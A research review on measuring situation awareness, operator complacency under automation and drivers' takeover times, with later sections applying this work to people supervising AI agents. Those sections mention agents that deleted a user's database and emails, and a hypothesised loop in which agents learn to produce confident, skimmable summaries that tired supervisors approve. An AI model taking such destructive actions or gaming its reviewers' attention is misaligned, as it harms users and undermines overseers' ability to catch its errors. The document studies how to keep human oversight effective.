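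Controllers who took longer to answer questions about the future had fewer conflicts between aircraft, the opposite of what we would expect if quick answers showed good awareness. Endsley and colleagues could not explain this, but suggest that controllers who were in trouble may have felt rushed and answered everything quickly. The controllers were also unfamiliar with the self-separation rules and faced several measures in each session, so this one study doesn't discredit the method.

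Live questions can also disturb the work. Zhang (2016) tested air traffic control students in a realistic simulator and found that they performed worse just after a SPAM question than just before it, even though they could signal when they were ready for it. *Reactivity Effects of Situational Awareness SPAM Questionnaires on Enroute ATC* (2026) likewise found that the questions affected inexperienced participants during the scenario, and that the effect depended on the level of awareness being tested.

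### Asking people to rate themselves

The Situational Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, needs no simulator and no prepared questions. R. M. Taylor developed it at Farnborough in Britain from the ways in which aircrew described flying situations. After the task, people rate ten items in three groups:

- **Demand** on their attention: how complex, variable and unstable the situation was
- **Supply** of attention: how alert they were, how well they concentrated and divided their attention, and how much mental capacity they had to spare
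- **Understanding**: how much information they had, how good it was, and how familiar the situation was

The researcher averages each group and combines the three averages:

**Situation awareness = Understanding − (Demand − Supply)**

The term in brackets is how much more attention the situation demands than the person has. The score is lower than their rating of understanding when they are short of attention, and higher when they have attention to spare.

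An invented example with ratings from 1 to 7 shows the difficulty. A controller in a busy sector rates understanding at 5, demand at 6 and supply at 4, for a score of 5 − (6 − 4) = 3. A second controller, who has a quiet shift and only a vague idea of the traffic, rates understanding at 3, demand at 2 and supply at 5, for a score of 3 − (2 − 5) = 6. The second controller understands less but scores twice as high because the work was easy. Taylor warned that the formula might need revising for work so undemanding that people become bored and complacent. Supervising a mostly reliable system is often work of that kind.

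Taylor defended including attention in the score, arguing that aircrew had coined the term "situation awareness" and that attention was part of what they meant by it. He also reported that SART scores accounted for about 30–40% of the variation in performance in his group's data. But scores that include workload may predict performance partly because overloaded people perform badly, regardless of how much they know.

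### Why people misjudge their own awareness

Self-ratings mostly don't match answers to factual questions. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews in the journal *Human Factors*, reports that some studies found moderate correlations between SART and probe scores, but most found no significant correlation. In the air traffic study, controllers who did better on the comprehension and projection questions tended to rate their understanding slightly lower.

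The basic problem with self-ratings is that people don't know what they have missed. A controller who never notices that an aircraft has turned has no reason to lower the rating. Self-ratings therefore seem to measure confidence more than knowledge. One study covered by the 2026 review recorded people's answers and how sure they were of them. SART scores rose with confidence but fell as accuracy increased. People also tend to judge their awareness by how things turned out, so a lucky success can raise the rating and a failure can lower it.

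Fighter pilots show a milder form of the same disagreement. In a study of 238 F-15 pilots included in Garland and Endsley's proceedings, supervisors' and fellow pilots' ratings of a pilot's situation awareness correlated at 0.91, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. Pilots' ratings of themselves correlated with the others' ratings at only about 0.45 to 0.57.

Even so, the colleagues' ratings may be a poor measure of awareness. Their scores for a pilot's situation awareness correlated at 0.98 with their scores for general ability as a fighter pilot, so they may have been reporting who had a good reputation. Similarly, experts in the air traffic study rated both the awareness and the performance of the controllers they watched, and one set of ratings accounted for 83% of the variation in the other. An observer who sees a controller do well will probably assume that the controller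 knew what was happening.

Self-ratings are still worth collecting as a measure of confidence. An operator who knows they have lost track can slow down or ask for help, but one who wrongly feels in command has no reason to. Researchers need both the rating and the factual score to tell the two apart.

### Do the scores predict performance?

The main evidence for probes comes from *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021), which covers 243 studies. Endsley looked at whether each method was sensitive, meaning that it detected differences researchers had good reason to expect, such as those between novices and experts or between two displays. SAGAT did so in 94% of cases, SPAM in 64% and other real-time probes in 73%. SAGAT and SPAM predicted performance equally well.

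The 94% applies to 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended, with real freezes, enough participants and separate scores for each question or level. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports 85.5% across all 152 studies in the sensitivity analysis, which is still well above SPAM's figure. SPAM also interfered with performance or added to people's workload in six of the 15 studies that checked, while SAGAT did neither in any of its 11 checks.

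Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, objected to how Endsley reached her conclusion about performance. A typical paper reports several correlations between awareness and performance, because researchers ask several questions and measure several outcomes. Endsley gave a paper the maximum score for predictiveness if at least one of them was statistically significant. A paper with one significant result out of ten therefore scored the same as one with ten out of ten.

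This rule makes success likely even when the underlying link is modest. Suppose the true correlation is 0.29 and a study has 24 participants, the median in the papers that Bakdash and colleagues examined. A single test then has a 41% chance of reaching significance. With three independent tests, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

**1 − (1 − 0.41)³ ≈ 0.79**

With more tests it approaches certainty.

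Endsley also averaged only the correlations that were significant or nearly so. In a study of 24 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to count as even nearly significant on the one-sided test she used. She left out anything weaker, so the average was bound to be fairly high.

Bakdash and colleagues reanalyzed 38 of the papers on Endsley's list, using all 241 correlations reported in enough detail. The average fell from Endsley's 0.46 to 0.29, and about 222 of the 241 correlations were below her average. They estimated that individual correlations could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.19 to 0.66. The 0.29 average may still be too high, because 14 of the papers also mentioned a total of 139 results without giving usable numbers, typically because the results were not significant. Since the reanalysis used Endsley's list, it tested her method and was not a new survey of the field.

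Bakdash (2021) and five co-authors systematically searched the literature and combined 678 correlations between situation awareness and performance from 77 papers, covering ten measures of awareness. The average correlation was 0.26, with a plausible range for individual results from −0.15 to 0.60. At 0.26, differences in measured awareness account for about 7% of the variation in performance, compared with about 21% at 0.46. They concluded that improving people's situation awareness may not meaningfully improve their work.

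In a brief reply in *Human factors and ergonomics*, Endsley and Sasangohar (2025) argue that the critics ignored how particular kinds of awareness logically relate to particular kinds of performance. They also point again to Endsley's meta-analysis, in which 89% of studies using objective measures found that awareness predicted performance, with an average correlation of 0.46.

The argument about relevance has some merit. Nobody would expect controllers' memory of aircraft types to predict how long they spend talking on the radio, and including many such pairs in an average will hide any stronger links. But Endsley's analysis identified the relevant pairs by checking which ones came out significant, so it can't show that the others were irrelevant. Repeating the figure of 0.46 doesn't answer that objection. Researchers could settle this by stating in advance which question should predict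 which outcome and reporting every result. Until they do, an average correlation of a little under 0.3 is the safer estimate.

*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), published in *Ergonomics*, combined 265 results from 87 studies and also found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. Of the seven influences on awareness it examined, the type of task had the strongest association, which is one reason to be wary of applying cockpit results to other jobs.

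The objection applies to sensitivity as well as performance. Bakdash and colleagues say that Endsley's sensitivity figures also rest on finding at least one significant difference. By that standard, the air traffic study is a success for SAGAT, although only one of its 19 SAGAT scores showed a significant difference. A method that produces more scores also has more chances to meet the standard, and the live questions in that study produced only eight.

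*Measuring Situation Awareness* recommends the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) as current best practice. It draws on 14 reviews, which cover at least 477 studies and 38 measurement tools, including self-ratings, observer ratings, probes and physiological measures such as eye tracking. SAGAT has the most evidence behind it, and most other tools have little. But according to the paper, the favourable evidence on SAGAT's validity comes from reviews by its inventor, although many researchers carried out the underlying studies.

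There is surprisingly little evidence that SAGAT gives consistent results. In a study of nursing students, a standard index of whether the questions measure the same thing ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, where 0.7 is a common minimum. Low values may be unavoidable if, for example, awareness of altitude and awareness of weather are separate things, but they are a reason not to combine the answers into a single score.

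### Do the probes measure awareness at all?

Some critics think freeze probes test memory. When the screen goes blank, a controller may be unable to recall an altitude they could have read from the display in a second. Endsley replies that her meta-analysis found no relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory, and that in an earlier experiment people could still report what they knew five or six minutes into a freeze. These findings answer the worry that people forget during the pause, but they don't show that someone who looks up a fact when needed is less aware than someone who remembers it.

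SPAM credits operators for knowing where to look, but its response times are hard to interpret. Whether it is the better choice depends partly on how long the operator has to act. A controller with three minutes to separate two aircraft has time to look up their altitudes, but a driver with two seconds to brake needs to know already that the car in front has stopped.

A second worry is that questions change what people attend to. For example, asking a controller about the weather reminds them to check it. Nadine Sarter and David Woods argued in 1995 that stopping a simulation to ask questions may disturb the awareness the researcher wants to measure, and that the questions prompt people to recall things they were not thinking about.

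Endsley's main defence is to ask about so many things that no single topic stands out. She also tested whether freezes affect performance. Six former fighter pilots each flew 15 simulated missions against four enemy aircraft. In a third of the missions they knew there would be no freeze, in another third they expected one that never came, and in the rest they expected one and it happened. They shot down almost the same number of aircraft in all three conditions. They were shot down slightly more often when they expected a freeze that did not come, but the difference was not significant.

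With only six pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. It also measured performance rather than awareness, which might change without affecting the number of aircraft shot down. *Measuring Situation Awareness* concludes that nobody has yet established whether freezes alter awareness. Freezes can also annoy people. The air traffic controllers rated the interference from SAGAT at 5.2 out of 10 and gave the live questions a low rating. Researchers can follow Endsley's advice and run half the sessions without freezes, then compare performance.

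Researchers disagree most deeply about where awareness resides. SAGAT measures it as something in one person's head. *Situation Awareness* (2015), a commentary on Endsley's model, contrasts this focus on the mind's structures with an approach that treats the mind as a means of adapting to what situations demand. Other researchers hold that awareness is spread across people and their tools. In a control room, one person may know about the weather and another about the traffic, while a flight strip records an altitude that neither remembers. Together, the people and tools can work well even if each person would do badly on a quiz on the whole situation.

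Researchers can partly measure a team's awareness by freezing the task for everyone at once and checking whether each person knows what their own job requires and whether colleagues agree about the things they need to share. Endsley found that shared awareness measured this way predicted team performance. But Salmon and colleagues reviewed 17 measures for use in military and emergency command, where people work in different places and exercises often take place in the field. They found existing methods inadequate and recommended combining several. The 2026 review found few tools that measure the awareness of a whole system of people and equipment.

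The critics are right that a low individual score does not prove that a team is unaware. But a record helps only if somebody reads it in time. If an agent's log lists a deletion and nobody opens the log, no supervisor is aware of the deletion. Researchers who want to count information held in tools toward a team's awareness therefore have to check that people find and use it, which is closer to what real-time probes measure.

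Explanations based on situation awareness can also be circular. If investigators infer that a pilot had lost situation awareness because the aircraft crashed, they can't then use that loss to explain the crash. Probes avoid this problem because they score what a person knows before anyone sees the outcome. Accident reports are written afterwards, so they are open to it, and "loss of situation awareness" can become a way of blaming the operator.

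### Comparing designs and judging people

With a correlation of 0.26, awareness predicts an individual operator's performance only weakly. If both are normally distributed, the operator with the higher awareness score in a random pair will also be the better performer about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even Endsley's figure of 0.46 would raise this only to about 65%. With the correlation at 0.26, about 39% of operators whose awareness score is one standard deviation above average will still perform below average.

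An individual's score is also noisy. If a controller answers a question about separation four times in a session, one lucky guess adds 25 percentage points. There is no general pass mark, because researchers write new questions for each job, and these differ in difficulty. An employer who used a freeze probe to certify supervisors would pass many poor ones and fail many good ones.

Comparing two designs is easier because, if the same people use both, differences in their ability largely cancel out, and averaging over many freezes reduces the effect of lucky guesses. The score for each question then shows what a display helps people to know, such as whether pilots were complying with advice in the air traffic study. Researchers still have to measure performance separately. In that study, the extra window helped controllers to follow what aircraft were doing, but they rated the work as more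 mentally demanding, and the number of conflicts did not fall significantly.

A company choosing between two dashboards for its supervisors could learn a good deal by having the same ten people use both and pausing the work at random. To find out whether a particular supervisor can safely be left in charge, it has to deliberately introduce faults and see how that person responds.

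## What happens to people who watch automation instead of doing the work?

People who watch automation instead of doing the task lose some of their ability to notice and handle its failures. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. A supervisor who can spot faults on the first day may be worse at it after months of watching a system that nearly always works. A short test of fresh, alert people can therefore overestimate how well they will supervise later.

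*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of this problem. It deals mainly with industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator then has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and both jobs depend on abilities that people keep up by running the plant themselves.

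An experienced operator moves a plant's output smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. An operator who has only watched for a long time may have become a beginner again, and may be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsiness. They will also be taking over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

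Diagnosis suffers in a similar way. People learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing the results, and they recall this knowledge more easily if they use it often. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out, but someone who has to take over at once must act on very little information.

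Watching is no easier. If a computer decides faster than a person can and weighs more factors, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company automated those decisions because human judgement wasn't good enough, Bainbridge saw no good basis for the operator's judgement of them. She concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get so little practice.

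### Telling the causes apart

Bainbridge's paper argues from other people's studies and doesn't measure how much each problem contributes. That matters because an operator can miss a failure for several reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| Cause | What happens | Measure that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Fading vigilance | Attention drifts when little happens for a long time | Catch rate by time on watch, with faults arriving at a steady rate |
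| Complacency | After a run of success, the person checks less than the risk justifies | How often the person checks, and the catch rate after different histories of reliability |
| Missing feedback | The automation hides signs that someone doing the task would notice | Probes about the current state, with and without the missing information |
| Loss of skill | The person can no longer diagnose or fix the fault | Performance without automation, before and after a long period of watching |

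Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Plants therefore need alarms, but someone still has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking in what they mean.

Automation can deprive operators of feedback by compensating for faults. A controller that keeps compensating for a slow leak will hold the pressure steady, so the operator sees nothing wrong until the leak is too large to correct. Displaying more information may not help. Bainbridge wondered how much people would learn from a display so clear that they never had to think about it. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), a US Army laboratory report, gives some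 support for her doubt. It found better comprehension with opaque displays than with transparent ones. People also maintained their comprehension when they chose for themselves when to hand over control.

### Keeping people in the decision

Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) tested whether people cope better with a failure if they have kept some part in the decisions. Their participants worked on a car-navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that uses stored rules to recommend or make decisions. The experiment compared five levels of control:

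- **Manual**: the person decides without help.
- **Decision support**: the system makes recommendations and the person decides.
- **Consent**: the system decides, but acts only if the person agrees.
- **Veto**: the system decides and acts unless the person objects.
- **Full automation**: the system decides and acts alone.

The expert system then failed, and the participants had to make the decisions themselves. Those who had worked with more automation were slower to decide and had lower situation awareness. The loss was mainly in comprehension, since people under full automation still knew the basic facts. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from actively working on a problem to passively receiving information about it.

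A later review expressed these results as Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). Tau was −0.84 for both performance after the failure and situation awareness, so both generally fell as automation increased. Because tau uses only the order of the results, it doesn't show how many seconds or correct answers separated the levels of automation.

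In an AI agent, an approval prompt corresponds to the consent level, and watching while ready to stop the agent corresponds to the veto level. But the participants' task was to choose routes, so the results don't establish that approval prompts keep supervisors alert. A person who clicks "allow" without reading the command is as passive as one who only watches.

Endsley's next experiment, published with David Kaber in 1999 as *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested 30 people on a control task that changed as they worked. People recovered less well from failures when they had played no part in carrying out actions. But the review found almost no overall relationship in this study between the amount of automation and performance after a failure (a tau of 0.03), and situation awareness rose with automation (0.60). Which parts of the work people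 keep may matter more than how much they keep.

### Complacency after a run of success

The best-known experiments on complacency came from Raja Parasuraman's laboratory at the Catholic University of America. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues had 24 people aged 19 to 43 fly a simple aircraft simulation. Participants kept a target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks while a computer monitored four gauges.

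The gauges malfunctioned 16 times in every ten-minute block. Normally the computer lit a red warning light and fixed the malfunction within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds from the start of the malfunction to notice it and press the right key. The computer caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for some participants and nine for others. For the rest, it alternated between the two rates from block to block.

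All participants began at a similar level. From the second ten-minute block onwards, those with the alternating computer caught significantly more of the malfunctions it missed. Their catch rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for people with a steady computer stayed low. In the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the computer's monitoring. The people who had worked with a steady computer improved but did not catch up.

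Whether the steady computer caught 14 malfunctions or only nine made no significant difference. This suggests that people stopped checking because the computer was predictable, even when it performed poorly. But the researchers divided 24 people among four patterns of reliability, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two steady ones.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the effect in 40 people over four 30-minute sessions. Steady reliability led to much worse detection of failures after about 20 minutes. When participants only had to watch the gauges, however, they detected failures very efficiently, whatever the computer's reliability. Fading vigilance can't easily explain that result, because vigilance should fade most when watching is the only task. The problem arose when other work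 competed for attention, as it usually does for someone who starts an agent and then answers email.

"Complacency" may be an unfair word for missing malfunctions. In the 1992 experiment, the researchers told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, and a missed malfunction corrected itself after ten seconds, so giving the gauges little attention may have been sensible. Before calling a supervisor complacent because of a low catch rate, a tester has to compare how often the person checks with how often they should, given the fault rate and the consequences of a miss.

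### Does more automation make failures worse?

If passive watching and complacency both grow with automation, people should be less able to cope when a more automated system fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher trees are, the farther they fall. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey, the same review that reanalysed Endsley's experiments. It combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. It counted a system as more automated if the system took on a later stage of the work, such as choosing actions as well as analysing information, or had more authority within a stage.

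| Outcome | Average tau with the degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload | −0.24 |

More automation was thus associated with better routine performance and worse performance after a breakdown. The harm seemed most likely when a system moved from analysing information to selecting actions. AI agents already select actions and carry them out.

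The benefit of automation during routine operation is well established, but the evidence on breakdowns is weaker. Only nine of the experiments measured how well people did the main task after a breakdown. Performance fell with more automation in five, showed no relationship to it in two, and rose with it in two, although in one of these last two the relationship was close to zero. The researchers also used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. With the more usual two-sided tests, neither the result for breakdowns nor the one for situation awareness would reach the 5% threshold for statistical significance.

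In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then looked for the effect in expert operators doing realistic tasks in a simulator of an entire nuclear power plant. The predicted trade-off did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning had doubted the theory for some time, and called a 2018 talk about their simulator studies *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. In another paper, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they ask whether the existing performance data can support design decisions in complex workplaces at all.

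In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the simulation, the measures and the results all limited what the nuclear study could show. As their title indicates, they accept that the degree of automation had no effect in this study but deny that it properly tested their theory. Their reply is somewhat convincing, because a trade-off means that automation improves routine work but makes failures harder to handle, so the fairest test is a system that clearly helps while it works. A non-significant difference is also weak evidence that no difference exists, especially if few people took part.

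But the reply only explains away a negative result. It does not show that the lumberjack effect occurs among nuclear operators, and the effect's proponents still need evidence from realistic work.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as a failure. The meta-analysis defined it as a complete breakdown of the automation that left people to do the task by hand. In 2024 Skraaning and Jamieson used several airline accidents to argue that real failures are more complicated. This difference seriously limits how well the older results apply to AI agents. The agents that deleted Lemkin's database and Yue's emails kept running and did the wrong thing, so their supervisors first had to notice that something had gone wrong.

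### From laboratory volunteers to trained staff

A laboratory volunteer who learned the task that morning has no skill to lose. Nuclear operators know their plant, practise for emergencies and work in crews with alarms and procedures, so they may well be able to handle a failure that a volunteer could not.

Training does not fully protect people, though. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) tested twelve professional pilots on a simulated attack task. The pilots responded faster to a separate monitoring task when they kept the final decision to release a weapon than when the computer handled the whole attack. In a US Federal Aviation Administration simulation, certified air traffic controllers had lower situation awareness with more automation. But wherever expert observers saw a difference in the controllers' performance, the controllers did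 better with more automation.

The laboratory experiments show that automation can make people worse at noticing and handling failures, but their figures can't be assumed to hold for trained staff. The nuclear result shouldn't reassure a company whose supervisors lack comparable training. A software developer who knows the code well but has never practised handling an agent's failures falls somewhere between the laboratory volunteers and the nuclear operators. Bainbridge's warning about generations also applies. Experienced staff may do well today because they once did the work by hand, so their results are a poor guide to how their successors will do.

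### Do AI agents weaken their own supervisors?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that Bainbridge's ironies now apply to AI agents. Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Samir Passi co-wrote the Data & Society primer on oversight. Their slogan is "oversight degrades the overseer", and they argue for it in four steps.

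Each time an agent makes a decision, the supervisor has to judge the action as an expert would, keep the agent's plan and earlier actions in mind, and anticipate side effects, usually while also trying to get their own work done.

Current agents make these demands hard to meet because they generate plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than people can read them, and ask for approval so often that people stop paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues base this claim partly on developers' own accounts, which can't show how many faults people miss. Better evidence is that people catch a smaller share of faults as a session of approval prompts goes on.

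A person facing a stream of prompts has too much to do, which is nearly the opposite of the problem vigilance researchers study, where watchers have too little to do. The remedies can conflict. Grouping an agent's actions into one large review reduces interruptions but leaves the supervisor idle for longer between reviews.

The third step is crucial, but it is also the weakest. Mitchell and colleagues say that extended use of AI wears away the abilities supervisors need, and they cite research on lost skills, weaker critical thinking and over-reliance. One study that recorded brain activity found reduced connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. But one would expect reduced connectivity while a program does part of the writing, and it doesn't show that people write or think worse afterwards. Writing an essay with a chatbot is also a different task from supervising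 an agent. The claim needs evidence that people who supervise agents for months become worse at catching faults than similar people who do not.

It is also unclear whether supervising itself causes the loss of skill. Bainbridge's operators lost skill because they no longer ran the plant, and she noted that operators who dealt with frequent alarms got plenty of experience. A developer who reads an agent's code closely every day may become a better reviewer but a worse programmer, a distinction missing from the paper's slogan.

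In the last step, the damage to supervision also affects the agent. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by whether users approve of what they do. If tired supervisors approve whatever sounds confident, training could reward agents for producing confident summaries that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and support it with research in which people preferred and trusted models that flattered them. They add that developers are moving towards AI-generated feedback, which they see as a further loss of human correction. But this move would also weaken the loop, because fewer careless human approvals would reach the training data.

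They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as people did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The first point is sound and shows that supervising an agent is harder than using a search engine, but people might still learn to do it. Measuring the same supervisors repeatedly would show whether they do.

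Mitchell and colleagues suggest several ways to check whether supervisors are still reviewing an agent's work carefully. A company can track whether review times fall while the approval rate stays the same, whether supervisors disagree with the agent less often over time, and whether they still ask for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are easy to record but ambiguous, since people should disagree less with an agent that has improved. Deliberately planted errors, which they call canaries, avoid that ambiguity because the tester knows each one is an error.

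Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators lose trust in it. Telling supervisors afterwards which errors were planted should reduce that problem. Parasuraman's results suggest varying how often the errors appear, since people could learn from a steady rate when to stop looking. Mitchell and colleagues add that employers could misuse such records to rate staff, and that people may learn to score well on the measure instead of supervising well.

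### Lapses and lasting loss

The experiments in Parasuraman's laboratory lasted a few hours at most, so they are evidence of lapses in attention, not of lost skill. The participants who had worked with a steady computer began to catch more malfunctions soon after it stopped helping, which they could not have done if they had forgotten how. In another experiment in the 1992 report, people handed a task to the computer for ten minutes and then took it back, repeating this four times. Their performance afterwards was not significantly worse than before. But each group had only six people, and the effects of a year of automation can't be inferred from ten-minute periods.

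To tell a temporary lapse in attention from a lasting loss of skill, a company would have to test its supervisors without the agent before they start supervising, again after several months, and once more after a proper rest. A comparison group that keeps doing the work by hand would show whether supervising caused any decline. If the supervisors' scores recover with rest, they were tired or inattentive, and breaks or shorter shifts should help. If their scores recover only after they have practised the work themselves, they had lost skill. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand briefly in each shift, or giving them time on a simulator if that was impractical.

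Even this test would miss a lack of skill in people who start their careers supervising agents. Their scores might never fall, because they had little skill to begin with. To see what they lack, the company would have to compare them with people who learned the job by doing it, while it still employs some of those people.

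## How long does a person need to take back control?

A supervisor who has been watching instead of working needs time to catch up before they can act usefully. Researchers have measured this time for drivers taking over from automated driving in well over a hundred experiments, mostly in simulators. Drivers typically start to steer or brake two or three seconds after a warning, but some take more than 20 seconds when nobody is hurrying them. In one experiment, drivers needed about 40 seconds to steady their steering.

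### How a takeover experiment works

Most of the experiments concern what the car industry calls level 3 automation. The car drives itself and the driver may do something else, but has to take over on request. At level 2, by contrast, the driver must keep watching the road. A typical experiment goes like this:

1. The participant sits in a simulator while the automation drives along a motorway.
2. The participant does a secondary task, such as reading, texting or watching a video.
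3. The car issues a takeover request, usually a sound and often a message on a display as well.
4. A hazard lies ahead, for example two crashed cars blocking the lane. Its distance sets the time budget. If the budget is 7 seconds and the car is travelling at 120 km/h, the hazard is 233 metres away when the warning sounds.
5. The simulator records what the driver does.

| Stage | What researchers record |
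|---|---|
| First reaction | When the driver looks at the road, and when their hands reach the wheel |
| First effective input | When the driver turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10% of the way |
| Quality of control | How close the car comes to a collision, how hard it brakes or swerves, and how much it wanders in its lane |

Takeover time usually means the time to the first effective input, although some researchers count any touch of the wheel or pedals. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, prefer to count only steering or braking that passes a threshold. They point out that the time people take to get their hands and feet ready hardly varies between situations, probably because the movement is largely a reflex. A threshold is an improvement, but it still can't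 distinguish a deliberate correction from a startled jerk of the wheel.

### Takeovers that nobody requests

In some experiments the car gives no warning, so participants have to notice the hazard unaided, and timing starts when it appears. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 experiments, which had 4,556 participants in total. In experiments that directly compared takeovers with and without a warning, the warning shortened the average takeover time by 0.58 seconds.

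That probably understates how much a request helps, because the averages leave out people who never react and so have no takeover time. Researchers who run experiments without requests therefore have to report how many people responded, as well as how fast.

A takeover request also tells the driver that they need to step in, which is possible only if the system has detected that it needs help. Takeover times measured after a warning would therefore be far too optimistic for cases like Lemkin's and Yue's, where the agent gave no warning.

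### What lengthens takeover time

The experiments yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. To find out what causes the differences, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment.

| Difference between the conditions | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
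| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| Driver can anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound instead of a purely visual warning | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and sound each come from five or fewer experiments. The effect of holding a device is better supported, because it also appeared when Zhang and colleagues analysed all 520 averages together. Part of the delay is physical, since moving the arms back to the wheel can take longer than perceiving the warning and thinking about it. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age.

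Practice makes people faster at taking over, so most published average takeover times are too low for a driver's first real emergency. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people went through several conditions, so many of the recorded takeovers were not their first. Someone whose car drives itself without trouble for months gets no such practice. *Drivers’ Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*, a study of 20 people in rush-hour traffic around San Francisco, also found that they got faster with experience.

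Drivers can take longer to respond when they have a larger time budget. In a 2013 experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, drivers took over in 2.10 seconds on average with a budget of 5 seconds and in 2.89 seconds with a budget of 7. Of the 2 extra seconds, only 1.21 were left for avoiding the hazard. A takeover time measured under one budget may therefore not hold under another.

### Drivers who are in no hurry

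When people have more time to take back control, they probably respond more slowly because they don't need to hurry. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a driver's ability to respond quickly from their motivation to do so. A driver with time to spare may check the mirrors and adjust their seat before taking the wheel.

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied unhurried takeovers, such as a driver might make before leaving a motorway. In a simulator, 26 people either monitored the automation or read a newspaper, and took back control when the car prompted them. The prompts came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds during normal motorway driving, according to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*, and there was no emergency.

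*‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (University of Southampton, 2017) reports that drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. Drivers who had been reading were slower than those who had been monitoring, and their times varied more. In the earlier studies that Eriksson and Stanton reviewed, mostly of urgent situations, drivers took back control in an average of 2.96 seconds and had an average of 6.37 seconds to do so.

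The driver who took 25.7 seconds might have taken over in three with a crashed car ahead, so the figure shows how long some people take when nothing forces them to rush, not how fast they can be. Eriksson and Stanton warn against using data from emergencies to decide how much notice drivers need for a routine handover. Their own figures may be too low for everyday use, because participants who got a request every minute or so were probably expecting the next one.

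### How long control takes to settle

People who respond quickly can still respond badly. Some studies in Zhang and colleagues' analysis found that short time budgets led to quick but dangerous reactions, such as violent braking or steering. In an earlier experiment by Natasha Merat and Hamish Jamson, drivers reacted to the handover signal immediately but braked less effectively than people who had been driving all along. Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues*, written for a British driverless-car project, attributes this to reduced situation awareness. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites a study in which some drivers pressed the brake, which counts as taking over by the usual definition, but could do nothing else to prevent a collision.

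*Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) measured how long drivers take to regain steady control. The researchers analysed data from 37 experienced drivers in a University of Leeds simulator, on a motorway with a 70 mph speed limit. On one drive, the automation switched off after every six minutes. On another, it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for ten seconds or more. Each time, the driver drove manually for a minute before the automation came back on.

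For about ten seconds after the automation switched off, drivers made few steering corrections. They then made many, and the car moved around more in its lane. Their steering settled after about 35 to 40 seconds, regardless of how the automation had switched off.

Merat and colleagues conclude that drivers had not yet properly resumed control in the first ten seconds, even though the car held its lane better during that time than just afterwards. A researcher who stopped measuring after ten seconds might have concluded that the driver had full control.

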